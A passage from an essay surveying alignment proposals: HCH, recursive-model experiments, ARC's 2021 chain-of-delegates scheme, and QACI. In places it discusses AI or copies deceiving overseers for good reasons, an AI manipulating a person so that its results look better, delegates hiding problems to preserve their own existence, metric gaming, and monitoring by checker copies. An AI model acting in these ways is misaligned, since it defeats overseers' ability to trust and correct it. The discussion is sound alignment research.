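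A theorem partly supports both men. In *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, Yang, Srebro and Li (2026) study a language model that can call a fresh copy of itself on a subtask and receives only the answer back. They prove that if each copy can hold S symbols in view, and S is at least the length of the input, the system can solve any problem that an ordinary computer solves in a number of steps exponential in S. Short-lived reasoners with little memory can therefore carry out extremely long computations together. But in the proof, each copy is like Yudkowsky's dog, keeping track of little more than the input and which step and tape cell of a simulated machine it is working on. The construction may also need exponentially many levels, and copies may repeat one another's work on a vast scale.

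Christiano replied to Yudkowsky that they disagreed about how far people can break thinking into parts, and that the way to find out was to run the experiment.

### Can short-lived reasoners pool their work?

The research group Ought set out to do this with people. It used the term factored cognition for splitting the work of answering a hard question into small pieces that a person can handle without knowing the big picture. Ought's *2018 07 16 progress update* (2018) reports only informal trials, each with a single user. Its *2018 12 31 progress update* (2018) reports that the group had extended Mosaic, its app for recursive question-answering, to several users at once and had built a lighter app called Relay.

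In a related game, programmers took turns at a mathematical puzzle for ten minutes each, leaving notes for whoever came next. One of the puzzles asks for the smallest cube whose digits can be rearranged to make exactly five cubes. The groups did not find such puzzles easy. One player sometimes spent his whole ten minutes reading a ten-page document. He made the most progress when a predecessor had left a well-defined next step, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers, which he could do without understanding the whole problem. The organizers could not tell how much the choice of puzzles was to blame, so the result is weak evidence about what practised teams could do.

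Language models make much larger trials possible, since copies are cheap and really do start from the same state. *Recursive Language Models*, by Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), keeps a long text outside the model, which writes code to inspect the text and to call further models on pieces of it. The OOLONG test requires a model to label nearly every line of a long list and combine the labels. OOLONG-Pairs requires it to consider nearly every pair of lines. At depth 0 the model can write code but has no helpers, at depth 1 it can call ordinary models, and at greater depths its helpers can call helpers of their own. These are the scores that Zhang and colleagues report, out of 100:

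| Setting | GPT-5, OOLONG | GPT-5, OOLONG-Pairs | Qwen3-Coder, OOLONG | Qwen3-Coder, OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 44.0 | 0.1 | 36.0 | 0.1 |
| Depth 0 | 36.0 | 43.9 | 43.5 | 17.3 |
| Depth 1 | 56.0 | 58.0 | 48.0 | 23.1 |
| Depth 2 | 56.5 | 65.5 | 26.0 | 19.0 |
| Depth 3 | 58.0 | 76.0 | 32.0 | 21.1 |

With GPT-5 as the main model and the smaller GPT-5-mini as its helpers, each extra level of helpers improved results, and the improvement was large on the pairs task. With Qwen3-Coder, an open model from Alibaba, the second level made results worse. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to Qwen3-Coder's frequent syntax errors, which spread once its helpers have helpers. Extra depth seems to help when the model is already reliable, so stronger models may be able to use deeper trees.

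Wang repeated part of this work with two other open models in *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026). On OOLONG, DeepSeek v3.2 scored 0 alone, 42.1 at depth 1 and 33.7 at depth 2. The zero is misleading, because the model had found answers but put them in long explanations that the scoring rule rejected. Kimi K2, which was already good at the task, fell from 86.6 alone to 60.0 at depth 1 and 55.0 at depth 2. Wang ran each condition only once, on 20 samples, so the smaller differences may be noise. In one failure at depth 2, the system had to find "special magic numbers" hidden in a text. It lost track of the text and answered with 2, 8, 20, 28, 50, 82 and 126, the magic numbers of nuclear physics. A copy of Hugh who receives a question without its background could make the same kind of mistake.

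How well delegation works depends a lot on who divides the problem. Zhang and colleagues also tried GPT-5.2 on a set of problems whose parts depend on one another. Its score rose from 38.7 alone to 50.6 with helpers, and to 65.6 when the researchers added hints about how to divide the problems. On the mathematical problems, helpers without hints cut the score from 26.0 to 5.6, and the hints raised it to 32.0. In HCH, Hugh gets no outside hints and has to find a good division himself at every level.

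When people already know how to divide a task, reasoners that each do a very short part can be very reliable. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) used language models to solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs between pegs, in more than a million steps without a mistake. A system with an error rate of 1 per cent a step would typically fail after about a hundred steps. The researchers cut the puzzle into the smallest possible subtasks, had models vote on each, and discarded answers with signs of trouble to reduce the mistakes that several models make together. But the Towers of Hanoi has a simple known method, and nobody has one for working out what a person would value after reflection.

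A group can fail to reach the right answer even when its members have all the needed facts between them. *Consilience* (2026) describes HiddenBench, a set of 65 decisions in which the facts everyone shares favour a wrong answer and the facts individuals hold privately reveal the right one. In the *BASIS* (2026) set-up, three or four AI agents decide alone, discuss the problem for eight rounds, and decide again. Across 15 models, groups kept settling on wrong answers despite having enough information between them, and larger models were not reliably better at pooling it. Human groups have the same weakness. This matters mostly for strong HCH, where copies talk among themselves. In the plain tree, one copy reads all the reports on his question, so a private fact gets lost only if its holder leaves it out or the reader overlooks it.

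### Does the whole keep the person's values?

HCH addresses the most obvious danger in the 2012 scheme, which is that a simulated person could lose his mind or drift away from who he was over a very long run. Each copy starts with Hugh's values and lives for only a day, so he has little time to change them. If the tree's answer is foreign to Hugh, the cause is therefore more likely to be how the copies' answers were combined than a change in any one copy. A later scheme also limits such changes by replacing long-running copies with fresh ones.

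Yudkowsky thought this was likely. When he pressed Christiano on what a big collection of small agents would look like, Christiano described people who live for one day and route messages to one another, none of whom has any concept of the whole. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after John Searle's thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese follows rules for manipulating symbols to produce fluent Chinese replies. Even if the system understands Chinese, the man doesn't, so he can't use it to order the food he likes. Similarly, good people who operate parts of a machine they don't understand can't make it pursue good ends.

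Christiano agreed that good parts don't guarantee a good whole, but he argued that a system goes wrong when something in it searches hard for results that nobody wanted. He therefore aimed to start with people who do no such searching and combine them in ways that add none. He conceded that amplification fails if such a search is the only way to gain capability.

A tree of copies can fail to serve its original purpose even when no copy is malicious and each does what it was asked. Suppose Hugh wants a video site to earn more money. One copy sensibly suggests getting more views. Another, who has heard only about views, works out how to count each one three times.

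Moral questions raise a harder version of this. Suppose Hugh asks how much of the future should go to animals. He sends out questions about which animals can suffer, how much, and how many there could be. Each reply looks careful, but together they imply that almost everything should go to insects. Nobody in the tree believed this when the day began, and the copy at the top has a few hours to decide whether he has learned something or somebody has made a mistake. If he rejects whatever he doesn't already find plausible, the tree adds little to his unaided judgment, but if he accepts whatever follows from the replies, he is no longer checking it against his values. This is Christiano's trade-off between a guarded person and a capable system. I see no clearly right balance, because how far to trust surprising conclusions is itself one of the things Hugh was supposed to reflect on.

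A copy can also keep Hugh's values and behave differently from him. We can't infer much about what a man would do with a trillion dollars from what he does without it, and a copy inside HCH has stranger resources than that. One critic imagines a copy who has learned that the reply "42" will save the world and that any other reply will doom it. If someone asks HCH for the capital of France, a decent Hugh will answer "42". He would also mislead the people outside if he thought they were about to do something terrible and there was no time to persuade them. This is a serious defect in a research assistant, but a reflector whose conclusions define an AI's goal is supposed to act on what Hugh would want if he knew more. Even so, people outside can't distinguish a Hugh who deceives them for good reasons from one who has gone wrong.

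Wei Dai has a more basic doubt, that human reasoning, including Hugh's, is too unreliable to be a good target. He cites people's overconfidence on nearly every subject, including ethics, and notes that most professional decision theorists would apparently take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. In that problem, you can take a closed box alone or add an open one holding a smaller sum, and a very reliable predictor has put a fortune in the closed box only if it expected you to leave the open one. Wei Dai considers taking both a mistake, which is disputed, but any mistake that experts make after long study would also support his point. He asked how future historians, having granted that human reasoning was very unreliable, would finish the sentence "HCH was a good approximation target for AI because". The kind of voting that solved the Towers of Hanoi won't help much here, because copies of one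 man tend to make the same mistakes. By then, Christiano thought the plans under discussion, which used AI to do alignment research, depended less on HCH being good than on whether teams of weak agents can keep a stronger one in check.

### A bureaucracy of one person

The alignment researcher John Wentworth compares HCH to an enormous bureaucracy and expects it to fail as bureaucracies do. Its members imitate humans, so they should have human habits, such as leaving out evidence against their own answers. He also expects messages to be selected for how well they spread. A copy far down the tree might ignore the question it was given and reply that the person at the top urgently needs to know something, with an argument attached. If the copies who read the argument tend to pass it on, it will travel upwards whether or not it is correct. A large enough tree will contain many such messages,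 and the ones most likely to be passed on will reach the top.

Wei Dai, though sceptical of HCH himself, thought this comparison left out two large differences. Hugh's copies all want the same things, unlike employees, whose interests differ from one another's and from their employer's. The copies are also free by definition, while employees are expensive. Economists attribute most of the inefficiency of firms to conflicts of interest, and their models would not work without such conflicts. So why would shared values and unlimited free labour not be enough?

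Wentworth answered that the difficulty is often a lack of information. He had worked at start-ups of about twenty people who mostly wanted the same thing, and they still had many coordination problems. Another participant described a shared house early in the Covid pandemic, where the housemates trusted each other's honesty but spent hours every week negotiating what each could do. They then put a price on risk, a dollar for each one-in-a-million chance of infection, and the negotiations largely stopped. Even friends with a common goal needed the price to judge how much an outing would burden the others.

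These cases show that shared values aren't sufficient for good organization. They don't show how badly a tree of copies would do, since the housemates could not create a thousand extra people to work out the rules, as HCH could. Wentworth replied to this point that designing good rules and checking that people follow them may be about as hard as the alignment problem. He thought copies of himself would politely refuse to take part in HCH as soon as they saw it. He was more hopeful about letting them form small teams and a society of their own, but he noted that most people probably believe a bureaucracy of themselves would work better than real ones, and that most of them are probably wrong.

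### More than one HCH

The equation HCH(Q) = H(Q, HCH) may have several solutions. Suppose that whenever Hugh faces a hard moral question, he puts the same question to the machine and repeats its answer. A machine that answers "yes" then imitates him perfectly, and so does one that answers "no". Both machines satisfy the equation, and nothing about Hugh gives a reason to prefer one over the other.

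The reader who proposed the ten-level example also raised this problem and gave more alarming cases. HCH might return a "universal answer" that brainwashes whoever reads it into returning the same answer. Or it might be irrationally convinced that God exists and that nobody can communicate the proof. Christiano agreed that HCH is not unique when chains of questions can go on forever, and said designers would have to work to rule out the bad solutions rather than count on a method finding the right one by magic.

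A finite tree has no such ambiguity, because the copies at the bottom answer alone and each higher level follows from the one below. Hugh's deference still makes the result fragile. If the bottom copy says "yes" because of something he happened to read that morning, every copy above him repeats it, however many levels are added. Training by amplification is fragile in the same way, since an early model's answer can become the advice that produces the next model's answer. The most likely self-sustaining errors may be ordinary. A pattern of flashing lights that hypnotizes its reader would stop working if a copy passed it on slightly wrong, whereas a flattering or frightening idea can survive retelling, because copies with the same human tendencies would fill in what was lost.

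### Ascription universality

In both the selection among messages and the Chinese Room worry, part of the tree has information that the rest lacks. In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano tried to define a property that would rule this out. A question-answering system is ascription universal if it is better informed than any computation somewhat simpler than itself. He thinks that whether iterated amplification is aligned depends largely on whether HCH has this property.

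The definition first requires a way to say what a computation believes. For the question-answering system, one can ask it. For any other computation, one may ascribe beliefs by any reasonable method. For instance, if a chess program playing Black chooses a move, an observer can assume that it is trying to win and infer that it "believes" the resulting line favours Black. Christiano did not formally define "reasonable", but the main condition is that ascribing the beliefs must not itself require the hard thinking.

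He then defines "better informed" from the standpoint of an observer with expectations E. Let E₁ and E₂ be the expectations of two other reasoners. E₁ dominates E₂ if, for every bounded quantity X and every suitably simple fact Φ about the two,

E[X | Φ(E₁, E₂)] = E[E₁[X] | Φ(E₁, E₂)].

In words, whatever the observer learns about the two reasoners' beliefs, her best guess about X is what she expects the first one to believe. If the first gives a bridge a 70 per cent chance of holding and the second gives it 20 per cent, she says 70. The system is universal if its stated beliefs dominate those of every computation C when it has only slightly more resources than C. This standard is very demanding because the observer must also prefer the system's beliefs to her own.

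Suppose HCH were universal, and some group of copies had become, in effect, a scheme for misleading the top of the tree. If the group "knows" why the scheme works, the tree knows it too. Christiano proposed using HCH to check its own work on this basis. Before a copy's answer is passed up the tree, other copies look for the best argument that the work behind it is harmful, then judge whether to suppress the answer. They check three times and take a majority vote. Suppose that a computation goes bad with probability one in a million, and that a check, being a hundred times larger, goes bad with probability one in ten thousand. The chance that at least two of three checks go bad is then about three in a hundred million. This calculation assumes that the failures are independent, but an argument that fools Hugh will probably fool all three groups of checkers. A separate technique, called security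 amplification, is meant to reduce that risk.

Universality also doesn't guarantee truth, because it is defined by the observer's trust. An observer might defer to a system because its arguments are persuasive for bad reasons, and the system would still meet the definition. Universality also depends on who the observer is. Christiano notes that a process judged by Alice can't be universal from his standpoint unless he thinks Alice knows everything he knows.

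Christiano doesn't expect HCH to be universal if Hugh reads whatever arrives, because arbitrary and complicated messages are likely to make a human behave badly. He would restrict Hugh to a small range of inputs that Hugh can handle sensibly. But some of what Hugh knows comes out only when he has a lot in front of him. He may be unable to say what is cruel about a plan until he has read all of it, and a copy who sees one sentence at a time will never notice the cruelty. The restricted tree is then no longer universal when measured against the whole Hugh. One could measure it against a restricted Hugh instead, but somebody would have to judge whether the restricted Hugh's view of things is good enough. Christiano admits that this risks begging the question, though he thinks it is probably all right.

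## A chain of delegates: the Alignment Research Center's 2021 proposal

HCH keeps Hugh's copies close to Hugh by stopping each one after a day. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, also ask a person to judge only one day at a time, but in their scheme her life continues from one day to the next. The person picks the version of herself she would most trust to take over tomorrow. That version picks who takes over the day after, and so on until someone in the chain understands enough to judge what the AI is doing to the distant future.

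The Alignment Research Center (ARC), Christiano's research organisation, published the report in December 2021, with the scheme in an appendix. Christiano and colleagues wanted to show that people might be able to guide a very powerful AI even if all it did for them was answer fairly simple questions honestly. They don't present the scheme as fully precise, or even as necessarily desirable.

### What an honest AI can tell her

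The report's main example is an AI that guards a diamond. The AI predicts what a camera will show after each possible plan, and its owners favour plans whose predicted pictures look good. Some plans keep the diamond on its pedestal, while others let a thief take it and feed the camera a false picture. The AI must in some sense know that such a plan interferes with the camera, or it could not have predicted the picture. Training it to report what it knows is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK.

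The appendix assumes a solution to a narrow version of this problem, limited to questions that already make sense to the person asking and have a clear answer. Suppose Alice asks Bob for the capital of France and he says "Paris", but someone has hollowed out part of his brain and a tiny machine there produced the word. The AI must not report that he learned the answer at school. If Alice instead asks for a random number and Bob says "7", the AI may attribute this to chance even if tiny machines nudged him towards it, because Alice never had a better explanation for why people say 7. An AI that is honest only in this narrow sense would therefore reveal that Bob had been replaced, but might not reveal that something had influenced him in a way nobody would recognize.

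A narrow AI also can't evaluate how good an action's consequences are. For instance, the far future may contain an alien form of life, and judging its moral worth may require concepts nobody has yet. The chain of delegates is a way to reach such a judgment from narrow answers.

### One day at a time

Suppose Ines, the woman whose scanned copies disagreed about animals, has such an AI. It is considering many actions, each of which leads to a possible world. Most of these worlds contain someone she could delegate to, such as herself tomorrow if the AI locks the door tonight, or herself tomorrow if it doesn't. She asks what happens to each of them over the next 24 hours. If one of them misses a meal, she will probably prefer the other. She does not try to work out the long-run consequences of her choice.

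Of all the people in all the worlds the AI is considering, she picks the one whose decisions she trusts most, H₁. Then H₁ picks H₂ from the same set of worlds. Ines can't ask H₁ anything, because H₁ is in the future and may never exist, so the AI predicts what H₁ would say. The same step repeats:

Hₙ₊₁ = the person whom Hₙ would most trust to decide next.

After many steps the chain reaches a final delegate, H_limit, and the AI takes the action it predicts H_limit would like best. These people are predictions, not software running on a computer, and the AI may know very little about the later ones.

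Ines will usually choose a near-future version of herself, since she trusts people who resemble her. She may choose someone else if she is about to die or thinks another person would decide more wisely, and she may even choose a machine. To help her, two AI systems could debate which delegate she should prefer, each supporting its claims by asking the honest AI factual questions.

The real world is not deterministic, so in practice Ines chooses a probability distribution over delegates. The next distribution is the one with the highest expected value according to a randomly drawn member of the current distribution. If the possible versions of Ines want different things, somebody has to decide how to weigh their wishes. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that this is not straightforward but believe it has a solution. Choosing a distribution can also be safer than choosing one favourite.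 A candidate who looks better than all the others may look that way because of a fault Ines can't see, and would then be unusually likely to choose badly.

### Why these people are not in a box

The person in the 2012 definition works inside a hypothetical computer of unlimited power. When Wei Dai asked what the 2021 proposal improved, Christiano answered that it relies on questions an AI should find easy, because they combine simple predictions about people with predictions about the future that any power-seeking AI would have to make anyway. The proposal also uses people in the real world, and ideally no delegate could tell herself apart from people who will really exist. Otherwise she might see a world that no sensible AI would bring about and conclude that she is one of the imaginary people whose job is to work out the utility function.

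The delegates can still consult predictions about hypothetical people if they want to, but the scheme doesn't force such predictions on them.

Wei Dai doubted that the questions would be so easy. After many hand-offs, the chain might lead to a person in a world the AI considers very improbable. An AI that seeks power only needs to predict likely futures, so it might have no skill at predicting someone in an unlikely one. Christiano replied that he has in mind delegates very similar to people who will actually exist. He too worries about very alien people, because they are hard to reason about and may behave oddly.

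He and his colleagues don't expect an AI to predict the views of distant delegates in any detail. It only needs to foresee that those people will be unhappy if they end up powerless. It can then keep people safe, acquire influence useful for many purposes, and wait for instructions. An unaligned AI faces a similar recursive problem, since it must gather resources for later copies of itself, which will do the same for still later copies. The aligned AI has the extra task of understanding what people mean by "safe" and how they want to change from day to day.

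This works only under strong assumptions. Keeping people safe and fairly happy must be relatively easy, even while the AI carries out complicated plans to gain influence. People must also accept a future in which AI systems take care of the basics, as present morality understands them, and mostly wait to be told what else is good. And both the AI and the people must be able to follow reasoning at least as complicated as the reasoning in the report. Christiano has called the core of the first two assumptions "strategy stealing", the idea that people with aligned AI could gain influence by the same methods as an unaligned AI.

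The argument is persuasive while every plausible delegate wants the same things from the AI, namely safety and resources. During that period, the AI doesn't have to know how much of the future Ines will eventually want to give to animals. By the time the answer matters, a real Ines or her successor should be there to ask. Under the 2012 definition, the AI can't put off the question in this way, because it can never talk to the boxed person. But the real successor's answer can be no better than the process that led to her.

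### Small errors in a long chain

Christiano and colleagues concede that small errors at each step may make the process go badly wrong. They compare the process to a bucket brigade, a line of people who pass buckets of water towards a fire.

To see how fast small errors can add up, suppose, purely for illustration, that each daily hand-off is sound with probability 0.999 and that the hand-offs are independent. Ten years contain about 3,650 of them. The chance that none has failed is

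0.999³⁶⁵⁰ ≈ 0.026,

or about 2.6 per cent. A person who chooses well 999 times in a thousand will almost certainly have chosen badly at least once.

One bad choice need not ruin the chain, though, because a later delegate may notice and correct it. If the chance of failure is 0.1 per cent a day and the chance of repair after a failure is 1 per cent a day, an error lasts about a hundred days on average. In the long run the chain then works properly for 0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.001) of the time, or about 91 per cent, and adding more years does not lower the figure. People live roughly like this when they fall in with bad company, regret it and leave.

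But a repair needs a delegate who still wants to make it. Suppose that one failure in ten alters Ines's values in such a way that neither she nor any successor sees anything to repair. Such a failure then happens with probability 0.0001 a day. The chance of avoiding it is about 69 per cent over ten years, but over a century it falls to 2.6 per cent again. Making these failures ten times rarer only makes the chain last ten times as long. What matters over a very long reflection is therefore how often a person changes in a way that also removes her wish to change back. (These figures also assume independent errors, and a blind spot that Ines keeps from day to day would behave differently.)

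Christiano and colleagues reply that the risk is reasonable and essentially inevitable. People already make daily choices that affect who they will be tomorrow, and their hope of reaching good conclusions depends on the same chain of delegation from each self to the next. Someone who wants to grow slowly and cautiously can still do so with an AI's protection. Christiano and colleagues see little hope of any other solution if our future selves can't work out what to do, even after many generations and with whatever tools they build.

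This is a fair answer to anyone who holds the scheme to a standard that no human life meets, but the comparison with ordinary life is too generous in one respect. Every day, Ines would choose the most appealing version of tomorrow's self from an enormous range that a powerful machine has laid out. Whatever makes a version appealing without making her wise would get a little stronger at each step. In ordinary life she has far less choice over who she becomes, and her neighbours' mistakes are mostly different from hers. In a separate discussion, Christiano granted that even without worries about AI it isn't easy to become the kind of people we would want to defer to, and said he did not have much confidence in us doing it well.

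### The paperclip advertisement

An outsider might also deliberately lead Ines astray, by arguing her into a position she wouldn't really endorse or by infecting her with a virus that slowly changes her values and has few visible effects in the meantime. She can check that tomorrow's Ines has eaten and hasn't been shot, but she can't check for this kind of tampering. A narrowly honest AI doesn't help either, because it may tell her that something happened by chance when it was part of a plan too clever for her to understand.

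Christiano and colleagues imagine a brilliant marketer who wants as many paperclips as possible and carefully chooses a ten-second advertisement to show someone. Five years after seeing it, the viewer decides that paperclips are wonderful and devotes her time to making them, and nothing in her thinking over those years looks wrong to her. An AI that judges outcomes by what she concludes after reflection will count this as a success.

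Their defence relies on this sort of influence being rare unless somebody selects for it. Suppose that, before seeing any advertisement, Ines would have been equally content to see any of a thousand, including the one the marketer chose. The version of her who saw the marketer's choice rates a world full of paperclips at +100, but the other 999 versions would rate it at −10. The average is (100 − 9,990) ÷ 1,000 = −9.89, so the AI counts the paperclip world as bad. Ines only needs to learn that one version of her disagrees with nearly all the versions she would have trusted just as much beforehand. She doesn't need to know how the manipulation works, or even that there was any.

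To make the comparison, the AI must consider what its adversaries could have done as well as what it could do itself. If it is as sophisticated as the marketer, it can presumably work out where the other advertisements would have led. If it isn't, it may know only that somebody is trying to influence her. Christiano and colleagues hope that the same general reasoning would still let it estimate how she would have turned out otherwise. They consider this plausible but far from certain, and add that reasoning about what other agents might have done could remain an open problem even after someone solves narrow ELK.

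Wei Dai asked what would happen if most unaligned AIs merged their aims, so that nearly every advertisement Ines might see pushed her in the same direction. Her versions would then agree, and comparing them would reveal nothing. Christiano admitted that even two AIs could cause this problem if each was ready to manipulate her whenever the other failed, and that the AI comparing her versions would have to vary all their decisions together. He then realized that he and Dai had different comparisons in mind. Christiano meant a comparison with the advertisements that a manipulator considered and rejected because they wouldn't have worked, and these exist no matter how many other AIs share the manipulator's aims.

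### Good arguments are rare too

Wei Dai then asked a harder question, which was why the same method wouldn't also filter out a good argument from a friend. If Ines happens to meet the one biologist who could convince her that insects suffer, and almost no other version of her hears the argument, the convinced Ines is the exception.

Christiano accepted this. If all goes well, he said, the method removes anything in the environment that significantly changes your values unless you specifically want it to. Ines could still ask to hear only some kinds of argument. But if she can't tell a helpful friend from a manipulative one, the method gives her AI no reason to work out the difference for her. In that case, Christiano said, "you're on your own". He suggested that people could reflect separately until they are wise enough to tell who is safe, or deal only with people they trust. They could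 also promise early on not to use powerful AI advisors, although he thought the time for such promises was passing quickly.

Elsewhere he described the idea as something like a whitelist, in which people decide in advance what they want to influence them. He acknowledged a difficulty that Wei Dai often raises. Other people shape much of what we think, and social life is partly competitive, so it may be hard to separate the influence we want from manipulation by people with AI advisors. A whitelist also works best for learning that Ines already knows she needs. She can ask to hear from biologists, but she can't easily list the conversation that will show her she has been asking the wrong question.

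### The wrong air

Christiano and colleagues found a case in which the comparison gives the wrong answer even though nobody is manipulating anyone. In their example, people can reason well only in air of a certain composition and pressure. In slightly different air they notice no immediate problem, but over the years they go mad, too gradually for an observer to tell at any one moment.

An AI that imagines Ines in many possible atmospheres will find that she eventually loses her mind in most of them, and that the normal atmosphere is an exception. If the AI trusts the majority, it will conclude that madness is the proper result of her reflection. The sane Ines and the Ines who loves paperclips both owe their conclusions to something very specific in their surroundings, and the AI can't use this comparison to distinguish a condition that reasoning requires from an attack on reasoning.

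The proposed patch is to favour the average version unless there is a good argument against doing so. One such argument is that a particular situation most resembles the environment to which people are adapted. The AI can try to keep people in the conditions that suit them, or look for the new conditions most like those, without understanding why strange air would drive them mad. The patch gives no special weight to what would have happened by default, because that may include manipulation by other people. Where the AI is uncertain, it can shield people from some changes or agree with other AIs to let things change slowly.

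This advice is sensible for air but harder to apply to books, cities or interaction with machines, which are all recent compared with the human species. Some of them probably improve people's thinking, so somebody has to decide which of the old conditions were necessary. Christiano and colleagues regard this as a general challenge for humanity in a time of rapid technological change rather than an alignment problem as such. They expect cautious and fairly simple reasoning to be enough at first, because changes in the atmosphere, unlike marketing, are not designed to outwit people.

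### Who judges a world

The AI itself may have a reason to manipulate Ines. Its task is to gain influence that she can use later, which could mean making money in a competitive economy. Turning the future Ines into someone who is delighted with whatever she has may be much easier.

To remove this incentive, Christiano and colleagues separate the person who evaluates a world from the people who live in it. Suppose that in world A the AI earns a fortune for Ines, while in world B it earns nothing and makes her easy to please. If each Ines rates her own world, B may get the higher rating. If the Ines of world A rates both, using the AI's honest predictions about B, she sees that her counterpart has no money and has been made easy to please. Making the Ines of world B happier about her poverty therefore doesn't raise B's rating. Christiano and colleagues describe this as a special case of decoupled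 reinforcement learning, a design Tom Everitt set out in 2018, in which feedback on an outcome comes from outside that outcome.

The separation protects the outside judge only if she can understand what she is looking at. A researcher who later examined the proposal pointed out that realistic futures may contain technologies, ideologies and customs that confuse her. She will then be tempted to ask whether the people there seem happy, which brings back the incentive to manipulate them. Christiano agreed that deferring in this way would bring the problem back, and said that real futures would be far more confusing than the paperclip example. He and his colleagues at ARC called bad outcomes that are very hard to tell apart from flourishing "flourishing-prime".

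But he thought the judgments in the chain would be much easier, because each covers such a short time. He wouldn't expect to know whether a person in 2030 was doing well, so he would ask a person in 2029, after a person in 2028 had confirmed that 2029 was going well. He called the process "a bit scary", though not really worse than the way people already plan their next year.

Wei Dai also asked how anyone would get H_limit's opinion about today's decision when she will be busy with her own life. One could copy her, put the copy in a virtual environment and explain the situation, but the copy would know that she wasn't living in the real world, which Christiano had wanted to avoid. Christiano answered that the AI should ask each delegate only what she wants her own future to look like. If the AI can't give her that because it failed to gather resources years earlier, the failure counts against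 the earlier decision and the AI explores a different path, without the delegate ever learning that her answer had this effect.

Christiano doubted that the strong form of this could work. A delegate may grow wiser and realize that something in her past was bad. If she reports it, the AI will choose a different past, and she will never exist. She may therefore keep quiet and claim to be content. More generally, people may look for signs that a possible future is their own and favour it for that reason. The AI then can't learn from them that it should have acted differently, and it loses much of its incentive to gather resources for them. Christiano saw no way to restore that incentive without giving up the separation between judge and judged. He thought related problems were even worse for many other ways of defining values, but said it was "not really clear how to handle that".

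An ordinary wish to go on existing is enough to set Ines's later selves against the original Ines, even if there is no attacker and no flaw in her character.

### Since 2021

The scheme assumes that narrow ELK has been solved. ARC ran a contest for ideas early in 2022, and its *ELK prize results* list 197 proposals and $274,000 in awards. Several entries had ideas new to the organisers, but most explored approaches that ARC had already considered. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano, back as the centre's executive director, describes its main work as finding mechanistic explanations of how neural networks behave and using them to detect misalignment. That work is relevant to whether an AI can be honest enough for the chain, but not to whether the chain would produce good outcomes.

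In a later exchange, *How is ARC planning to use ELK?*, a participant worried about the person at the start of the chain. The participant said that some people truly want to hurt others to get ahead and would resist any attempt to remove that wish, and asked what would happen if each of them had an AI that amplified what they want. Christiano answered that he would be happy if AI gave people the time, space and safety to work out what they want, while keeping their options open. He thought people should decide when and how AI takes part in their moral development, rather than having to accept its effects to stay competitive. He added that every proposal he had seen for replacing ordinary moral deliberation with AI seemed really bad to him.

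The proposal is more modest than extrapolating anyone's volition. If a cruel man starts the chain, he will pick the possible tomorrow he likes best. If he suddenly develops a conscience in one of them, that change will count as suspicious when the versions are compared, unless it also happens in most of the other tomorrows he finds acceptable.

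## QACI: one researcher's answer, replayed with different questions

In ARC's chain, a person's life continues from one day to the next, so a change in her values can reach all her successors. Tamsin Leake, who founded the research group Orthogonal, proposed returning to the same moment each time. Her scheme is to take a real period of one person's work and determine what that person would have written by the end of it if a file on their computer had contained a different question. The answer may include another question for the same period, so a long reflection can consist of many short ones that all start from the same state.

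QACI, pronounced "quashy", stands for question-answer counterfactual interval. In *an Evangelion dialogue explaining the QACI alignment plan*, Leake has characters from a Japanese animated series work out the mathematics, and describes the scheme as an implementation of coherent extrapolated volition.

Suppose Ines agrees to be the person. A program fills a file with about a gigabyte of random data, and she opens it. She knows that if the file contained a readable question, she would work on it for a week and save a reply, but it contains only noise. The designers switch on the AI only after the week is over. In *a rough sketch*, an early version of the scheme, the AI also received a real answer file, but the later mathematics requires only the question file.

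The gigabyte of random noise almost certainly exists nowhere else on Earth, so a formula that contains it can identify this file, and through the file this week and this person, without defining what a person is. The AI can learn what Ines is like by other means, such as asking her. It has no opportunity to manipulate the Ines whose answer counts, because her week ended before the AI started and a fixed text supplies the first question.

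### Finding a file inside a universe

The AI's goal has to be a piece of mathematics, so it can't simply refer to "the file on Ines's laptop". Leake and Persson, in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal-goal*, start from all the universes that a computer could run. Simpler starting states get more weight, and the state after n steps gets a weight proportional to 1/(n + 1)². After a thousand steps, a state weighs about a million times less than the first one. If the weight halved at each step, that state would weigh 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times less, and a universe as old as ours would hardly count.

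The formula uses pairs of programs, f and g, to find the file. Program f separates the complete state of a universe into the file and everything else, and g combines everything else with a different file of the same length. For example, in a toy universe whose complete state is the number 447198, the file might be the middle two digits. Program f returns 71 and the remainder, 44__98. Program g can then insert 35, giving 443598. The pair has worked if f finds 35 when it runs on this new state. In a universe like ours, the programs would have to identify which arrangements of matter are a laptop's memory.

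Many pairs would find the file in silly ways. For example, one version of f could contain the whole gigabyte and "find" it in any universe. The formula favours simple programs, so this one's length counts heavily against it. It also favours fast programs and replacements that leave most of the universe's history intact. Among the states where a pair works, the formula takes those closest in time to its starting point.

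The designers supply two further bundles of data, one made before the question file and one made after it. Leake and Persson suggest including an explanation of the plan, the AI's code, a copy of Wikipedia and a language model. The formula searches for a question file that comes after the first bundle and before the second.

Once g has inserted a question, the formula runs the altered universe forward and searches for Ines's reply. A short reply such as "yes" would turn up almost everywhere, so each reply carries a signature of about two billion bits, computed from the reply and the question together. The computation has to be feasible for the people involved but not for the AI or for f and g, which could otherwise produce signed replies themselves instead of finding Ines's. Leake and Persson suggest using a computation that requires a quantum computer and restricting the AI to ordinary computers.

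### From a reply to a score

In simplified notation, the score that the AI tries to maximize is

S(a) = Σₕ w(h) · Σᵣ P(r | h, q₀) · uᵣ(a).

Here a is an action the AI could take, and S(a) is its score. The symbol Σ means a sum, first over hypotheses h and then over replies r. Each hypothesis specifies a universe and where in it the question file and the two bundles are. Its weight, w(h), is higher when the universe is simple and the data are easy to find. The inserted question, q₀, is a text such as "return a good scoring of actions". P(r | h, q₀) is the share of the usable replies, by weight, that match r if h is true and the file contains q₀. Reply r describes the function uᵣ, which gives every action a mark between 0 and 1.

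The shares add up to 1 within each hypothesis. Without this adjustment, a universe would lose influence just because Ines's reply was hard to find there, and Leake and Persson want her to be free to do complicated things. They are less sure about averaging the marks and consider a bargaining rule that would give agents less to gain from threats.

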